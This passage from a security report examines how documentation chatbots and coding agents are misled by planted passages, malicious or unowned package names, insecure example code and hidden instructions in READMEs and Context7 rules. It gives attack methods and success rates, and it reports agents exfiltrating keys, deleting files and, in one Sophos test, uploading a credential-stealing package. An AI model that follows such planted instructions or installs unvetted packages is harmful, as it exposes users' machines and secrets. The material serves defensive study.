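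Adding keyword search has a similarly mixed record. Thornton tested 50 attacks on 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer forum about computer security. Each attack planted two documents whose wording an algorithm had adjusted to bring their embeddings close to the question's. Embedding search returned both among the first five results in 38% of the attacks, but embedding search combined with BM25, a keyword search method, never did. The adjustments hadn't added the question's words to the documents, so BM25 ranked them low.

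When Thornton optimised the documents for both searches at once, 20% to 44% of the attacks got through. That test used a sample of 2,000 documents, where planted text competes with fewer passages, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 38%. Keyword search therefore stops text that only an embedding model would rank as relevant, but it does little against a planted passage written in the user's words, as the BM25 calculation for `send_batch` shows.

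### When an agent does the searching

An agent can search again when something looks odd, which might expose a false passage. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic retrieval, warns that every further search is another chance to retrieve planted text.

Korn compared the three designs using GPT-5-mini in each. The test used 921 factual questions and 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, with one planted passage per question. In the standard design, the model answered from the ten best matches. In the second, an agent could search any number of times and open documents. In the third, which Korn calls a recursive language model, the program collected every passage from every article the search had turned up, typically about 2,600 passages. The model then wrote code to go through them and called itself on parts of the text. Without planted passages, all three designs answered about 92% of the questions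 correctly.

Korn planted either a plain false passage, not written to match the search, or a CorruptRAG passage, written to match the question and dismiss other sources as outdated.

| Design | Plain false passage, all questions | Plain false passage, where retrieved | CorruptRAG passage, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.8% | 52.1% | 83.0% |
| Agent | 11.4% | 17.1% | 45.9% |
| Recursive | 18.7% | 18.9% | 27.0% |

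A planted passage must be both retrieved and believed, so the two rates multiply. In the standard design, the search found the plain passage for about 61.5% of the questions, and the model adopted its claim in 52.1% of those cases. The product is 32%, close to the measured 32.8%. Every design retrieved the CorruptRAG passage for nearly every question, so the last column shows how often the model believed it. The agent therefore outperformed the standard design almost entirely because it judged the text better, perhaps by looking for confirmation elsewhere. It repeated the attack's language about outdated or incorrect sources in 63% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% for the standard design.

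The recursive design took a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11 for the agent and 6.4 for the standard design. Korn could not tell whether the recursive design resisted the planted passage better because of how it reads or because it had 2,600 passages to compare with it.

The test favoured the defender in two ways. Korn kept only questions for which the search also found a correct passage, and they were general-knowledge questions that GPT-5-mini may have been able to answer from memory. An agent asked about a company's internal software cannot answer from memory, and if only one page covers the subject, further searches cannot confirm what that page says.

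Rewriting the question before searching can weaken these attacks. Zhang and colleagues found them less effective in conversations over several turns, where the program rewrites each question, so planted text written for the original wording matches less well. Chatbots such as Ericsson's already rewrite questions to make follow-ups clear.

### Newer models

Planted passages mislead stronger models less often, but the improvement varies by attack and by model. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared five single-passage attacks on four cheaper models and four leading ones, and all five were less effective on the leading models. The drop was considerable for appeals to invented authorities and much smaller for an attack that presented the false claim as newer information. The paper's own attack succeeded on 52.3% of questions with GPT-4o, 69.3% with GPT-5.2 and 39.7% with GPT-5.5, so newer models are not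 always more resistant.

Thornton gave five models five genuine documents and two planted ones in each of 15 scenarios. GPT-5.3 repeated the attacker's instructions in 7 scenarios and Llama 4 in 14. A grader judged Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies unsafe in only one. Zhang and colleagues had also found Claude more resistant than other models. But Thornton's questions included how to bypass a company's login system, which models may refuse to answer whatever the passages contain. The results are therefore weak evidence of how models would handle planted passages when asked an ordinary question about settings.

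The best models may be harder to mislead about software than about other subjects. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues with outdated documents, GPT-5.5 gave up a correct answer on 2 of 18 software questions, compared with 74 of 83 medical questions. But the software sample is tiny and includes only questions the model could answer without documents. People who depend on retrieval ask about new releases, rare settings and private code, where the model has no remembered answer to weigh against a misleading document.

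### Manuals, wikis and forums

All these tests start with the planted text already in the index. For documentation, getting it there is often the hardest step, and how hard it is depends on which sources the builder included.

| What the index takes in | How false text gets in | What it competes with |
|---|---|---|
| Official manual only | A maintainer accepts a bad change, or someone takes over a maintainer's account | Often nothing, because the false text can replace the true text on the only page about the subject |
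| Public wiki | Someone with an account edits a page or adds one | Any manual page on the subject, and other editors who may undo the change |
| Manual with forum posts and issue threads | Anyone who registers can post | The manual page, if there is one, and other replies |

The official manual is the hardest place to plant a passage, but one planted there would be very dangerous. The search would return the altered page for the same reasons it returned the original, so the attacker wouldn't need to outrank the correct page. There might also be nothing else in the index that contradicts the planted passage.

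A wiki relies on people to notice bad edits. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and Wikipedia has far more people checking edits than a software project's wiki does. On Google's glog wiki, an outdated build setting stayed on the installation page until researchers reported it. After someone undoes a bad edit, the chatbot's users remain exposed to it until the next indexing run.

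Forum posts and issue threads are the easiest places to plant text. Forum threads also usually open with a question in a user's own words, so they match later questions better than a reference page does. A passage that repeats a question word for word looks odd in an encyclopedia but looks like any other thread on a forum. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that at least 8 of 21 published evaluations of defences used planted text that repeats the question in this way, which makes detection look easier than it is.

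The risk is greatest for problems the manual doesn't cover. If it doesn't explain an error message, the only passages about that error may come from a forum, and a false reply there would have no official page to compete with. If Cursor's support bot had searched a public forum about the logouts, one post with an invented reason could have supplied its answer. Common problems are safer because many users post working solutions, and a planted answer has to compete with all of them.

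Whether an attacker can plant a passage also depends on who can register. Forum threads make up about 44% of the documents in the ATLAS index, but only members of the experiment can write them, so an attacker would need to be a member or take over a member's account.

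## Malicious packages and insecure code spread through documentation

A planted install command can do far more damage than a planted wrong default for `retry`, which makes some emails arrive twice or not at all. Developers paste commands from a chatbot's answer into a terminal, and coding agents run them directly. The attacker's program then runs on the developer's machine, with access to any passwords and code stored there.

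Public registries make such packages easy to publish. Anyone with an account on PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript) can register an unclaimed name, even one that suggests a product they have no connection to. A package can also run commands during installation, so it can do harm before any program uses it.

*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) lists the usual ways attackers name malicious packages. Some misspell a popular library, such as `requesqs` for `requests`. Others pick a name that sounds like a security update or a part of the library, such as `numpy-core`. Attackers can also use a company's internal package names, like those Lasso found in Bing's stored copies, if the company hasn't registered them publicly. Ye and colleagues note that malicious packages used to do limited harm because few people came across them. A chatbot can now show such a name to every developer who asks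 about the genuine library.

### Getting a model to recommend the package

Ye and colleagues tested this on an index of public code snippets in Python, Rust and JavaScript, which stood in for documentation. They took genuine snippets that use a popular library and added a comment beside the line that loads it, recommending the attacker's package as safer or more reliable. They also added a short nonsense string, which an algorithm had chosen to bring the snippet's embedding closer to those of questions about the library.

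The attacker in this test could not see users' questions but had similar ones. The researchers used 80% of a set of programming questions to prepare the planted snippets and the other 20% to test them. For each test question, the model received ten passages. The attack succeeded only if the model's code loaded the attacker's package, so a mention in a comment did not count. The table gives the success rate for some of the names.

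| Genuine library | Attacker's name | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python, charts) | `matplotlib_safe` | 68% | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| seaborn (Python, charts) | `malware_seaborn` | 53% | 47% | 27% | 27% |
| pandas (Python, data tables) | `pandas_v2` | 36% | 38% | 23% | 20% |
| scikit-learn (Python, machine learning) | `sckit-learn` | 45% | 39% | 0% | 6% |
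| NumPy (Python, arithmetic) | `cumpy` | 19% | 21% | 4% | 3% |
| requests (Python, web requests) | `requstss` | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper (Rust, web pages) | `rsscraper` | 63% | 67% | 96% | 47% |
| uuid (JavaScript, identifiers) | `uuid_safe` | 10% | 1% | 5% | 4% |

Ye and colleagues report attack success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, but among the Python libraries, the rate exceeded 50% only for matplotlib with GPT-4o mini and for seaborn with GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. The seaborn rates seem to be based on only 15 questions, since every rate published for that library is a multiple of one fifteenth. JavaScript was much harder to attack, probably in part because only about two of the ten retrieved passages were planted, compared with four to seven for Python.

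Reassuring names such as `matplotlib_safe` mostly worked better than misspellings such as `requstss`. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to correct typing errors. Misspelling, the classic trick on package registries, may therefore work less well on models than on people, but the evidence is weak because the misspelled and reassuring names belong to different libraries. Of the five names tried for seaborn, none of them misspelled, `malware_seaborn` had the highest average success, which suggests that the comment recommending the package mattered more than the name.

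A plain comment is also easy to write. One sentence about security, without the nonsense string or any tuning, worked on 19% of the matplotlib questions with GPT-4o mini. On questions about SciPy, a library for scientific computing, the plain comment did slightly better than the full attack.

In a test with DeepSeek-V3, the attack began to succeed more often once planted text made up 0.01% of the whole collection, or 3% of the documents that mentioned matplotlib. The 3% figure is more useful for a documentation index, because planted text competes only with passages on the same subject. If an index has 30 passages about a library, adding one planted passage is enough to exceed 3%.

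### What the attack assumes

The attacker can add documents to the collection but cannot change existing ones or inspect the chatbot's models. However, the researchers got their main results by using the same embedding model to prepare the planted snippets and to search the index, which favours the attack. When the chatbot searched with each of three other embedding models, the attack's success rate on pandas fell from 36% to between 1% and 30%. On scikit-learn it fell from 45% to 13% with one of them and to zero with the other two. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that a re-scorer might weaken the attack.

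The attack also depends on the developer. The study assumes that she doesn't know the library's official name, doesn't read the retrieved passages, and installs whatever the error message reports as missing, but it measured none of these steps. When a Python package is missing, the program stops with an error message naming it, and the natural response is to type `pip install` and that name. A regular matplotlib user would probably question `matplotlib_safe`, but a newcomer might not, and newcomers are the people most likely to ask a documentation chatbot.

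The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and those better at programming were not reliably safer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best coding models of its time, loaded the attacker's package on 50% to 96% of the questions about the five Rust libraries. Ye and colleagues also got the Copilot coding assistant to suggest a malicious package in one demonstration, but did not measure how often such assistants are misled.

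### Official pages with names that nobody owns

An attacker may not need to plant anything. In September 2024, Jeremy Howard of the AI lab Answer.AI proposed that websites publish a file for AI tools called llms.txt (rud.is, 2026). The file contains a short summary of the site and a list of links. A companion file, llms-full.txt, holds the full text of the linked pages. Some documentation hosts, including Mintlify, generate an llms.txt for every site they run, according to the website auditor Lumar.

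In 2026 Alon Hertz and his colleagues at an Israeli startup checked 6,214 working websites run by big technology firms, arms suppliers and Fortune 500 companies, and found 8,265 llms.txt files. According to the security expert Bruce Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), 120 of the files, or about one in 70, named at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered. Each of the 120 was on a different site. Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), a Russian account of the research, reports 227 instructions that refer to such packages or domains, including ordinary `pip install` and `npm install` commands.

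The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when someone ran them. Within an hour the server received a connection from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

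That record matters because some installations of any new package come from security companies. Sophos describes a test, accidentally connected to the internet, in which Claude found a document with instructions for developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Claude opened an account and uploaded a malicious package under that name. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded it, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs and analyses new packages. The malicious code stole credentials there and used them to get further into the company's network. Download counts alone would therefore have been weak evidence that Hertz's packages had reached coding agents.

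The researchers also tested agents directly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. They asked each agent to build and run a small project with a vendor's software, using all of the vendor's documentation. The request did not mention llms.txt or any package. Two GPT-5 models, Luna and Sol, ran the test package at least 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30% of the time.

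These models are much newer than those in *ImportSnare*, and the more autonomous ones did worse. Resisting a false claim requires judging which passage to believe, but here the official page was genuine and the user had asked for the installation, so nothing in the text would make a more capable model suspicious. The page also belonged to the vendor, so the attacker did not have to get a planted passage retrieved or believed. Hertz told an interviewer that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth".

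It is less clear how many agents are exposed. Lumar cites a finding by Ahrefs, a company that analyses web traffic, that 97% of 137,000 llms.txt files never receive a request from an AI bot, and Google has said it doesn't use the files. But the Ahrefs figure covers websites of all kinds, and coding assistants such as Cursor do use the files to look up documentation. A bad install command in llms-full.txt probably also appears on an ordinary page, since the file copies the site's pages, and any chatbot that indexes the site could find it there.

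### How neglect becomes an opening

At least one outsider had registered a package name from these files before the researchers did. The file from Clerk, which makes login software, included the command `npx clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`. The `npx` program runs a tool if it is already installed, and otherwise downloads a package of that name from npm, the public registry. The real tool comes with Clerk's plugin `@clerk/eslint-plugin`, so the command was safe for anyone who had installed the plugin, but anyone else would get whatever package had that name on npm.

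Clerk had not registered the name there, but someone else had. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, has listed the package as malicious since July 2026. The package contained no working code, but according to a fuller copy of the entry at Mondoo, it sent the user's name, the machine's name, the current folder and the time to an outside server during installation. This data showed little more than who had installed the package, but its owner could have published a more harmful version at any time. Xakep reports that Clerk corrected its documentation after the researchers warned the company.

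Most such names come from mistakes or neglect. A project changes its name but its documentation keeps the old one, or a writer mistypes a name or forgets to replace a placeholder. Web addresses also lapse when a company stops paying for a domain. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, points out that these are old, ordinary defects. They did little harm because a developer whose install command failed would look for the right name. Once a stranger has registered the name, the command succeeds, so there is no error message that might lead someone to fix the page.

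A command of this kind starts out outdated and becomes malicious without anyone editing the page. An indexing job that compares content hashes won't detect the change, because it happened in the package registry. Filtering for recent or official text doesn't help either, since the page may be both. Checking that the package exists doesn't protect users once an attacker has registered it.

Maintainers rarely look at llms.txt files, because they don't appear on the site that people read. The trade publication webhosting.today (2026) found these files at 110 of the 736 hosting and infrastructure companies it audited, and none of the 110 had a control to detect changes to the file. Such a control would detect a planted edit, but to find abandoned names, a company also has to check regularly who owns each package and domain in its documentation.

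### Names that models invent

Attackers can also register names that models tend to make up, even if no page has ever contained them. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*. In tests by Dasu and colleagues, 16 of 17 models gave advice on an imaginary package when a user asked for it by name. TrendAI, a security company, watched an advanced coding agent produce a plausible package name and then fail with a "module not found" error. If an attacker had registered the name, the agent would have installed the attacker's code. Unit 42, security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, describes the same danger with web addresses that models invent for real companies.

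The rate at which a model invents package names does not measure how often attacks succeed. An attacker needs a name that the model invents repeatedly, and must register it before the model suggests it to another developer.

Retrieval removes some of these names. Majdoub and colleagues found that a system for looking up official documentation cut GPT-5's invented imports by more than half. Retrieval helps less when the documentation doesn't cover the question, because the model may then supply a name that sounds right. If a page shows only how to load a library, the model may also have to guess the name used to install it. The two names can differ, as with scikit-learn, which Python programs load as `sklearn`.

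Retrieval can also spread an invented package name once someone has written it down. Aikido, a security company, traced one such name, `react-codeshift`, through the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. The name resembles those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. It had spread to 237 code repositories, and real attempts to download the package followed. An Aikido researcher had registered the name before an attacker could.

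An agent that follows one of those files does not make up the name itself, and a chatbot that cites one reports its source accurately. A forum reply that someone pasted from a chatbot, or a manual that a model drafted, could also contain an invented name. Comparing the answer with its sources would not catch the error, because the name appears in the source.

### Working code with a weakness in it

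Planted documentation can also do harm without a malicious package, by giving the model insecure code to imitate. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) tested this in *CodePoisonRAG* with 85 planted functions, 65 in Java and 20 in C. Each was written for one programming task and contained one of ten types of security weakness, such as letting an outsider insert commands into a database query.

Gadey and colleagues began with real functions whose developers had already fixed a security flaw. One lets a user download a log file by name and first passes the name through `securityCheck`, which keeps the request inside the log folder. The planted version replaces this check with `trim()`, which only removes spaces at either end of the name. It still returns the right file for an ordinary name, so a developer who tries it will see nothing wrong. But an outsider can enter a name that leads out of the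 folder and read other files on the server. The researchers also added a false comment to each function, such as a claim that it validates all file paths.

The planted functions made up 0.7% of an index that also held 12,053 genuine entries. The attacker knew what kind of task a user would ask for, but not the chatbot's models or the contents of its index. For each task, an embedding search followed by a re-scorer chose three passages, and these included the planted function all 85 times. Rewording the questions did not change this result. The re-scorer did not filter out the planted functions, which were real answers to the task and were not split into pieces. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, by contrast, splitting and re-scoring defeated an older attack.

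Three small open models then wrote code for each of the 85 tasks, with and without CodeGuarder, a system that looks up advice on relevant security weaknesses and adds it to the prompt. An attack counted as successful if the search returned the planted function and the model's code contained the chosen weakness.

| Model | Without security guidance | With security guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (0.80) | 34 of 85 (0.40) |
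| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (0.93) | 60 of 85 (0.71) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (0.80) | 51 of 85 (0.60) |

Code Llama still wrote code with the weakness in 25 of the 85 tasks when it was given the repaired functions instead, so planting added about 54 cases for that model. The false comments contributed almost nothing, since the attack worked 77 times with the planted code alone.

The rates also depend on the grader. Gadey and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, judge whether each program contained the weakness. When DeepSeek-Coder-V2 judged the same Qwen programs, the success rate was 1.00 instead of 0.80 without guidance and 0.61 instead of 0.40 with it. The researchers preferred the stricter grader, so the published figures are the lower ones, but a difference of about 20 points means they are rough estimates.

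The attack is also mostly limited to the tasks it targets. On 50 programming tasks that the planted functions weren't written for, the model received a planted function only eight times. Six of the resulting programs were insecure, though some of them might have been insecure anyway.

The retrieval result should carry over to chatbots with stronger models, because the search runs before the model that writes the code receives any text. The success rates are a much poorer guide to how stronger models would perform, because the largest of the three models tested has 16 billion parameters, Code Llama dates from 2023, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning. Qwen, the newest of the three, gained most from the security guidance, which suggests that better models can make more use of a warning. Leading models of 2026 would probably also recognise textbook faults, such as a C function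 that writes text into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. A missing check that is specific to one company's software is harder to spot, because the model needs information that the check is required, and it has no source for that if the planted example is the only page on the subject.

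## Hidden instructions in documentation

A planted passage can also contain instructions for the model. Changing the default for `retry` on a Mailwren page gives the model a false statement that it may repeat, whereas adding a line that asks AI assistants to recommend a rival library gives it an instruction that it may carry out. The second attack is called *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

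A false statement about `retry` affects only answers about retries, but a hidden instruction doesn't have to concern the user's question. The model may also reject a false statement because another passage or its own memory contradicts it, whereas an instruction makes no claim for a correct manual page to contradict. The search must still return the page that contains the instruction, but an attacker can choose a page on something developers often ask about, such as installation. An instruction can also be harder to detect from the answer. If it makes the model leave out a security warning, every sentence in the answer may still match the retrieved passages, in which case a faithfulness check won't detect the omission.

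### Why a model may obey a page

Websites that use databases have long had a similar problem, in which outsiders type commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the builder's instructions, the question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens.

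Documentation makes this harder because it is full of legitimate instructions to run a command, edit a file or set a password, and a developer who asks an agent to install a library wants it to follow them. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, call this the "Trusted Executor Dilemma". A builder could tell a program that summarises emails to ignore every instruction in them, but a coding agent that ignored every instruction in a setup guide could not do its job.

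*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and gave the first systematic account of the attack. Earlier research had mostly studied users who typed manipulative requests to a model themselves. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an outsider who never uses the chatbot can manipulate other people's conversations by placing text where the chatbot will retrieve it. They wrote that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions".

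Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on their own test programs built on GPT-4. Text on a web page that was invisible to people still influenced Bing Chat when it read the page in the browser's sidebar. They also named code repositories and collections of documentation files as routes for an attack. An attacker often had to state only a goal, because the model worked out how to persuade the user. Their evidence consists of worked examples on models that are now old, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

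### What an order can achieve

The harm depends mainly on what the program around the model allows it to do.

| System | What a hidden order can bring about | What must happen before harm is done |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that only writes text | A wrong or one-sided answer, a missing source, a harmful link, a request for the user's password, a refusal to answer | The user believes the answer or acts on it |
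| Chatbot whose answers contain working links | The same, and parts of the conversation sent to an outsider inside a web address | The user clicks, or the page loads the address by itself |
| Agent that can read files and run commands, but has no way to send data out | Deleted or altered files, insecure settings | The agent acts, unless it has to ask first |
| Agent that can also send data | Stolen passwords, access keys and code | The agent acts, unless it has to ask first |

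When a chatbot can only write text, the user is the last safeguard, and probably a weak one. Greshake and colleagues warn that people may trust a search assistant's reply more than they would trust a fraudulent email. Leaking the conversation can do harm even when the subject is a public manual, because people who ask for help often paste in error logs or configuration files, which can contain access keys.

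Kao and colleagues tested hidden instructions on four agents and found that an agent's permissions matter a great deal. All four tried to follow the instructions, but only Anthropic's Claude Computer Use managed to send the private file. OpenDevin, an open-source agent, found the right file and wrote the correct command, and failed only because it ran in a closed environment that blocked outgoing traffic.

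### The Context7 case

Context7, an Upstash service that supplies library documentation to coding assistants, let outsiders send instructions to those assistants. Anyone can submit a repository or website to it, and library maintainers could write "Custom Rules", instructions to AI assistants on how to use the documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Context7 passed these rules on without filtering or changing them.

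Researchers at Noma Security's Noma Labs discovered the flaw and named it ContextCrush. VulnCheck's security advisory, *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, credits Eli Ainhorn. The researchers put harmful instructions into the rules of a library entry. When a developer asked only for the library's documentation, the documentation service she had installed also sent these instructions to her coding assistant. The assistant searched for files where developers keep passwords and keys, sent their contents to a repository the researchers controlled, and then deleted local files under the pretext of a clean-up.

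Noma reported the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work on a fix the next day and released it on 23 February. The fix filters the rules and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports that there is no evidence anyone exploited the flaw before then.

Upstash already knew that hidden instructions were a danger. Its *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025), published ten weeks before Noma's report, describes a detection model that scanned each code snippet before Context7 stored it. Context7 did not index snippets that the model flagged with high confidence. The rules evidently did not go through a check like this, since they reached assistants unfiltered, even though their purpose was to give assistants orders. Rules are also harder to screen than manual pages. A filter for manual pages can look for text that addresses an AI, but every rule does that, so a filter for rules has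 to judge whether the order is harmful.

An attacker would still have needed developers' assistants to look up the poisoned library. Upstash itself described one way this could happen. A search for Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, returned both the official documentation and a copy under another account. The copy had the same quality score and slightly more snippets. Upstash therefore added a reputation score, based on factors such as the account's age, its followers and the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) its projects have on GitHub. Noma's researchers replied, in effect, that people can manipulate such signals. A reputation score also can't help if an attacker takes over the account of a well-known library.

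The official rating understates what the flaw could do to a developer. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, gives VulnCheck's score of 6.4 out of 10, or "medium", while Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical. The score counts harm to the faulty product separately from harm to connected systems, and VulnCheck entered no harm to Context7 and the highest level of harm to the connected machines. The score is also lower because the attacker needed an account and the victim had to make a request, but creating an account is easy and the request was routine.

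Before Noma raised the problem, another security company, Backslash Security, told Upstash in 2025 that it had found ways to plant harmful content through Context7. Backslash noted that in Context7's disclaimer, the company says it "cannot guarantee the accuracy, completeness, or security" of the documentation. Shannon, an engineer on the project, writes in *Quality and Safety in Context7* that Context7 now screens submissions in two stages and has a separate process for the packaged instructions known as skills. Shannon does not say what share of attacks the screening catches.

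### Setup instructions that leak files

The Context7 demonstration did not measure how often the attack succeeds. Kao and colleagues did so for a more common kind of text, a project's README file. They collected 500 README files from public GitHub projects in five programming languages and added a harmful step to the setup instructions in each. The step looked like routine maintenance, such as a backup, but would send a private file from the user's machine to someone else. Two other people checked that each addition was plausible for the project.

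Most of the experiments used Claude Computer Use with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the private file reached an outside server that they ran. A refusal, a wrong file or an empty placeholder counted as a failure. The attack succeeded in up to 85% of cases. The project's programming language, the position of the planted step in the documentation and the share of the text it took up made little difference.

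The wording of the instruction mattered more. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports that direct commands worked about 84% of the time. When the researchers phrased the step as a suggestion, the agent more often treated it as optional and skipped it.

The researchers also moved the step out of the README to a page one or more links away. Help Net Security reports a success rate of about 91% for a step two links away, which is higher than the maximum in Kao and colleagues' summary. The rate fell beyond two links. The table shows a smaller test with seven attempts for each combination.

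| What the planted step asked for | In the README | One link away | Two links away | Five links away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the file to an online document service | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Copy the file to a server with a command | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Email the file to someone | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

With seven attempts, a difference of one or two means nothing, but the gap between email and the other two methods is large. All three methods send the file off the machine. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email as risky, but not uploads or file transfers.

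They attribute the fall after two links to the agent growing more cautious, though it may simply have stopped following links. They propose limiting agents to one level of links, but by their own figures, an attacker would still succeed six or seven times out of seven with uploads and copies.

Fifteen people then reviewed three of the altered files each, and none identified the planted step as suspicious. In 53.3% of the 45 reviews the reader pointed to nothing abnormal, and in another 40% the reader noted only awkward grammar or phrasing. But the researchers had asked participants to look for unclear or incomplete sentences, and had not mentioned security. The participants were mostly graduate students with technical backgrounds at one European university. The result suggests that people who read a README in the ordinary way will miss such a step. It doesn't show that a security reviewer,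 or a maintainer who checks changes line by line, would miss it.

Kao and colleagues also tested four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in a simulation where the models could call functions that would have leaked data if real. The models called such a function in 46% to 79% of cases. These rates count only attempts, so they aren't comparable with the 85%. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

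### Mozilla's demonstration

In June 2026 two researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, attacked a developer's machine without putting any malicious code in the project. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a public repository with ordinary setup notes. When a developer asked Claude Code to get the project running, it followed the notes, hit an error, and applied the fix that the error message recommended. The fix ran a script that fetched further commands from outside the repository. These gave the researchers control of the machine with all the developer's permissions, including access to any keys stored there. The developer saw only two routine status messages.

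A reviewer who read every file would not have found the harmful commands, because they were not in the repository. The attacker could also change them at any time without editing the project. Hall and Engelbrecht point out that no single system had all the information, since Claude Code handled an error message and never received what the script would fetch.

Their account covers one successful run and doesn't give a success rate or the model version. A person following the same notes by hand would have run the same script, so the weakness isn't specific to AI. With an agent, though, it is more likely that nobody reads the script before it runs.

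Both this attack and the README study used steps that looked like part of the user's task, without openly addressing an AI or asking it to abandon its work. A model that has learned to ignore text such as "disregard your user" may therefore still follow a harmful setup step. It may also follow install commands in vendors' documentation that name packages nobody owns.

### How well current models resist

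AI companies now test how well their models resist injection and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below are from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests, as reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
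|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% at the first attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model's replies | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 3.77% on average |
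| GPT-5.6 Terra | The same | 3.32% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The same | 2.94% on average |

Except for the figures for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts at a graphical interface, these rates are far below those in the README study. This suggests that newer models have improved, although the tests differ too much to say by how much. The two companies' rows also cannot be compared with each other. The attacks on Opus 4.8 may have been harder to resist than those on Opus 4.6, so its 2.09% rate does not show that it was more vulnerable in coding tasks.

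Instructions hidden in other people's text remain the weak point. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of attacks in which the user typed the manipulative request, less than one seventy-fifth of its failure rate for hidden instructions. OpenAI's direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find such weaknesses.

The interface figures for Opus 4.6 show that the success rate of a single attempt doesn't predict the result of repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded after 20 attempts. Only 78.6% had succeeded after 200, so some of the test situations must have been much easier to break than others. An attacker can look for an easy situation and use it repeatedly. He can also test his text privately on the same commercial model that his victims use.

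An attacker who plants text in a popular library's documentation does not need a high success rate, because many people's agents read the same page. If an attack worked 3% of the time and 1,000 agents read the page, about 30 would follow the planted instructions. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages do not give the probability of a breach in practice. Some of those 30 agents would have nothing worth stealing or no way to send it, and others would have to ask their users first.

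Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result until then on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. It calls the later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. These results are rankings, and even a top-ranked model can sometimes fail.

Independent researchers continue to find attacks that work. In August 2026 Johann Rehberger, who specialises in prompt injection, reported an attack on Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 that he said succeeded 80% of the time. It targeted "auto mode", which Anthropic had recently made the default and which is supposed to protect users from such attacks. According to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, auto mode sometimes even stopped the agent from halting the harmful code. Rehberger's 80% is the success rate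 of one working attack, whereas the figures in a system card are averages over many attacks, most of which fail. A builder deciding what an agent may do unsupervised should give more weight to the success rate of a working attack, because an attacker will use the best method he has.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, hid instructions throughout a library's source code to target agents checking the library for security flaws. The attack worked on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with their automatic approval settings, and it needed no plug-ins or instruction files. A documentation chatbot that indexes source code reads the same kind of text, usually without being asked to look for threats.

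### Attacks outside tests

The Context7, README and Mozilla attacks were all demonstrations by researchers, who sent any stolen data to places they controlled. The lack of evidence of real attacks through Context7 is only mildly reassuring, because such an attack would leave few traces. The harmful rule was on Context7's servers, not on the developer's machine, and whoever wrote it could presumably have removed it afterwards. In Mozilla's demonstration, the commands were not in the project.

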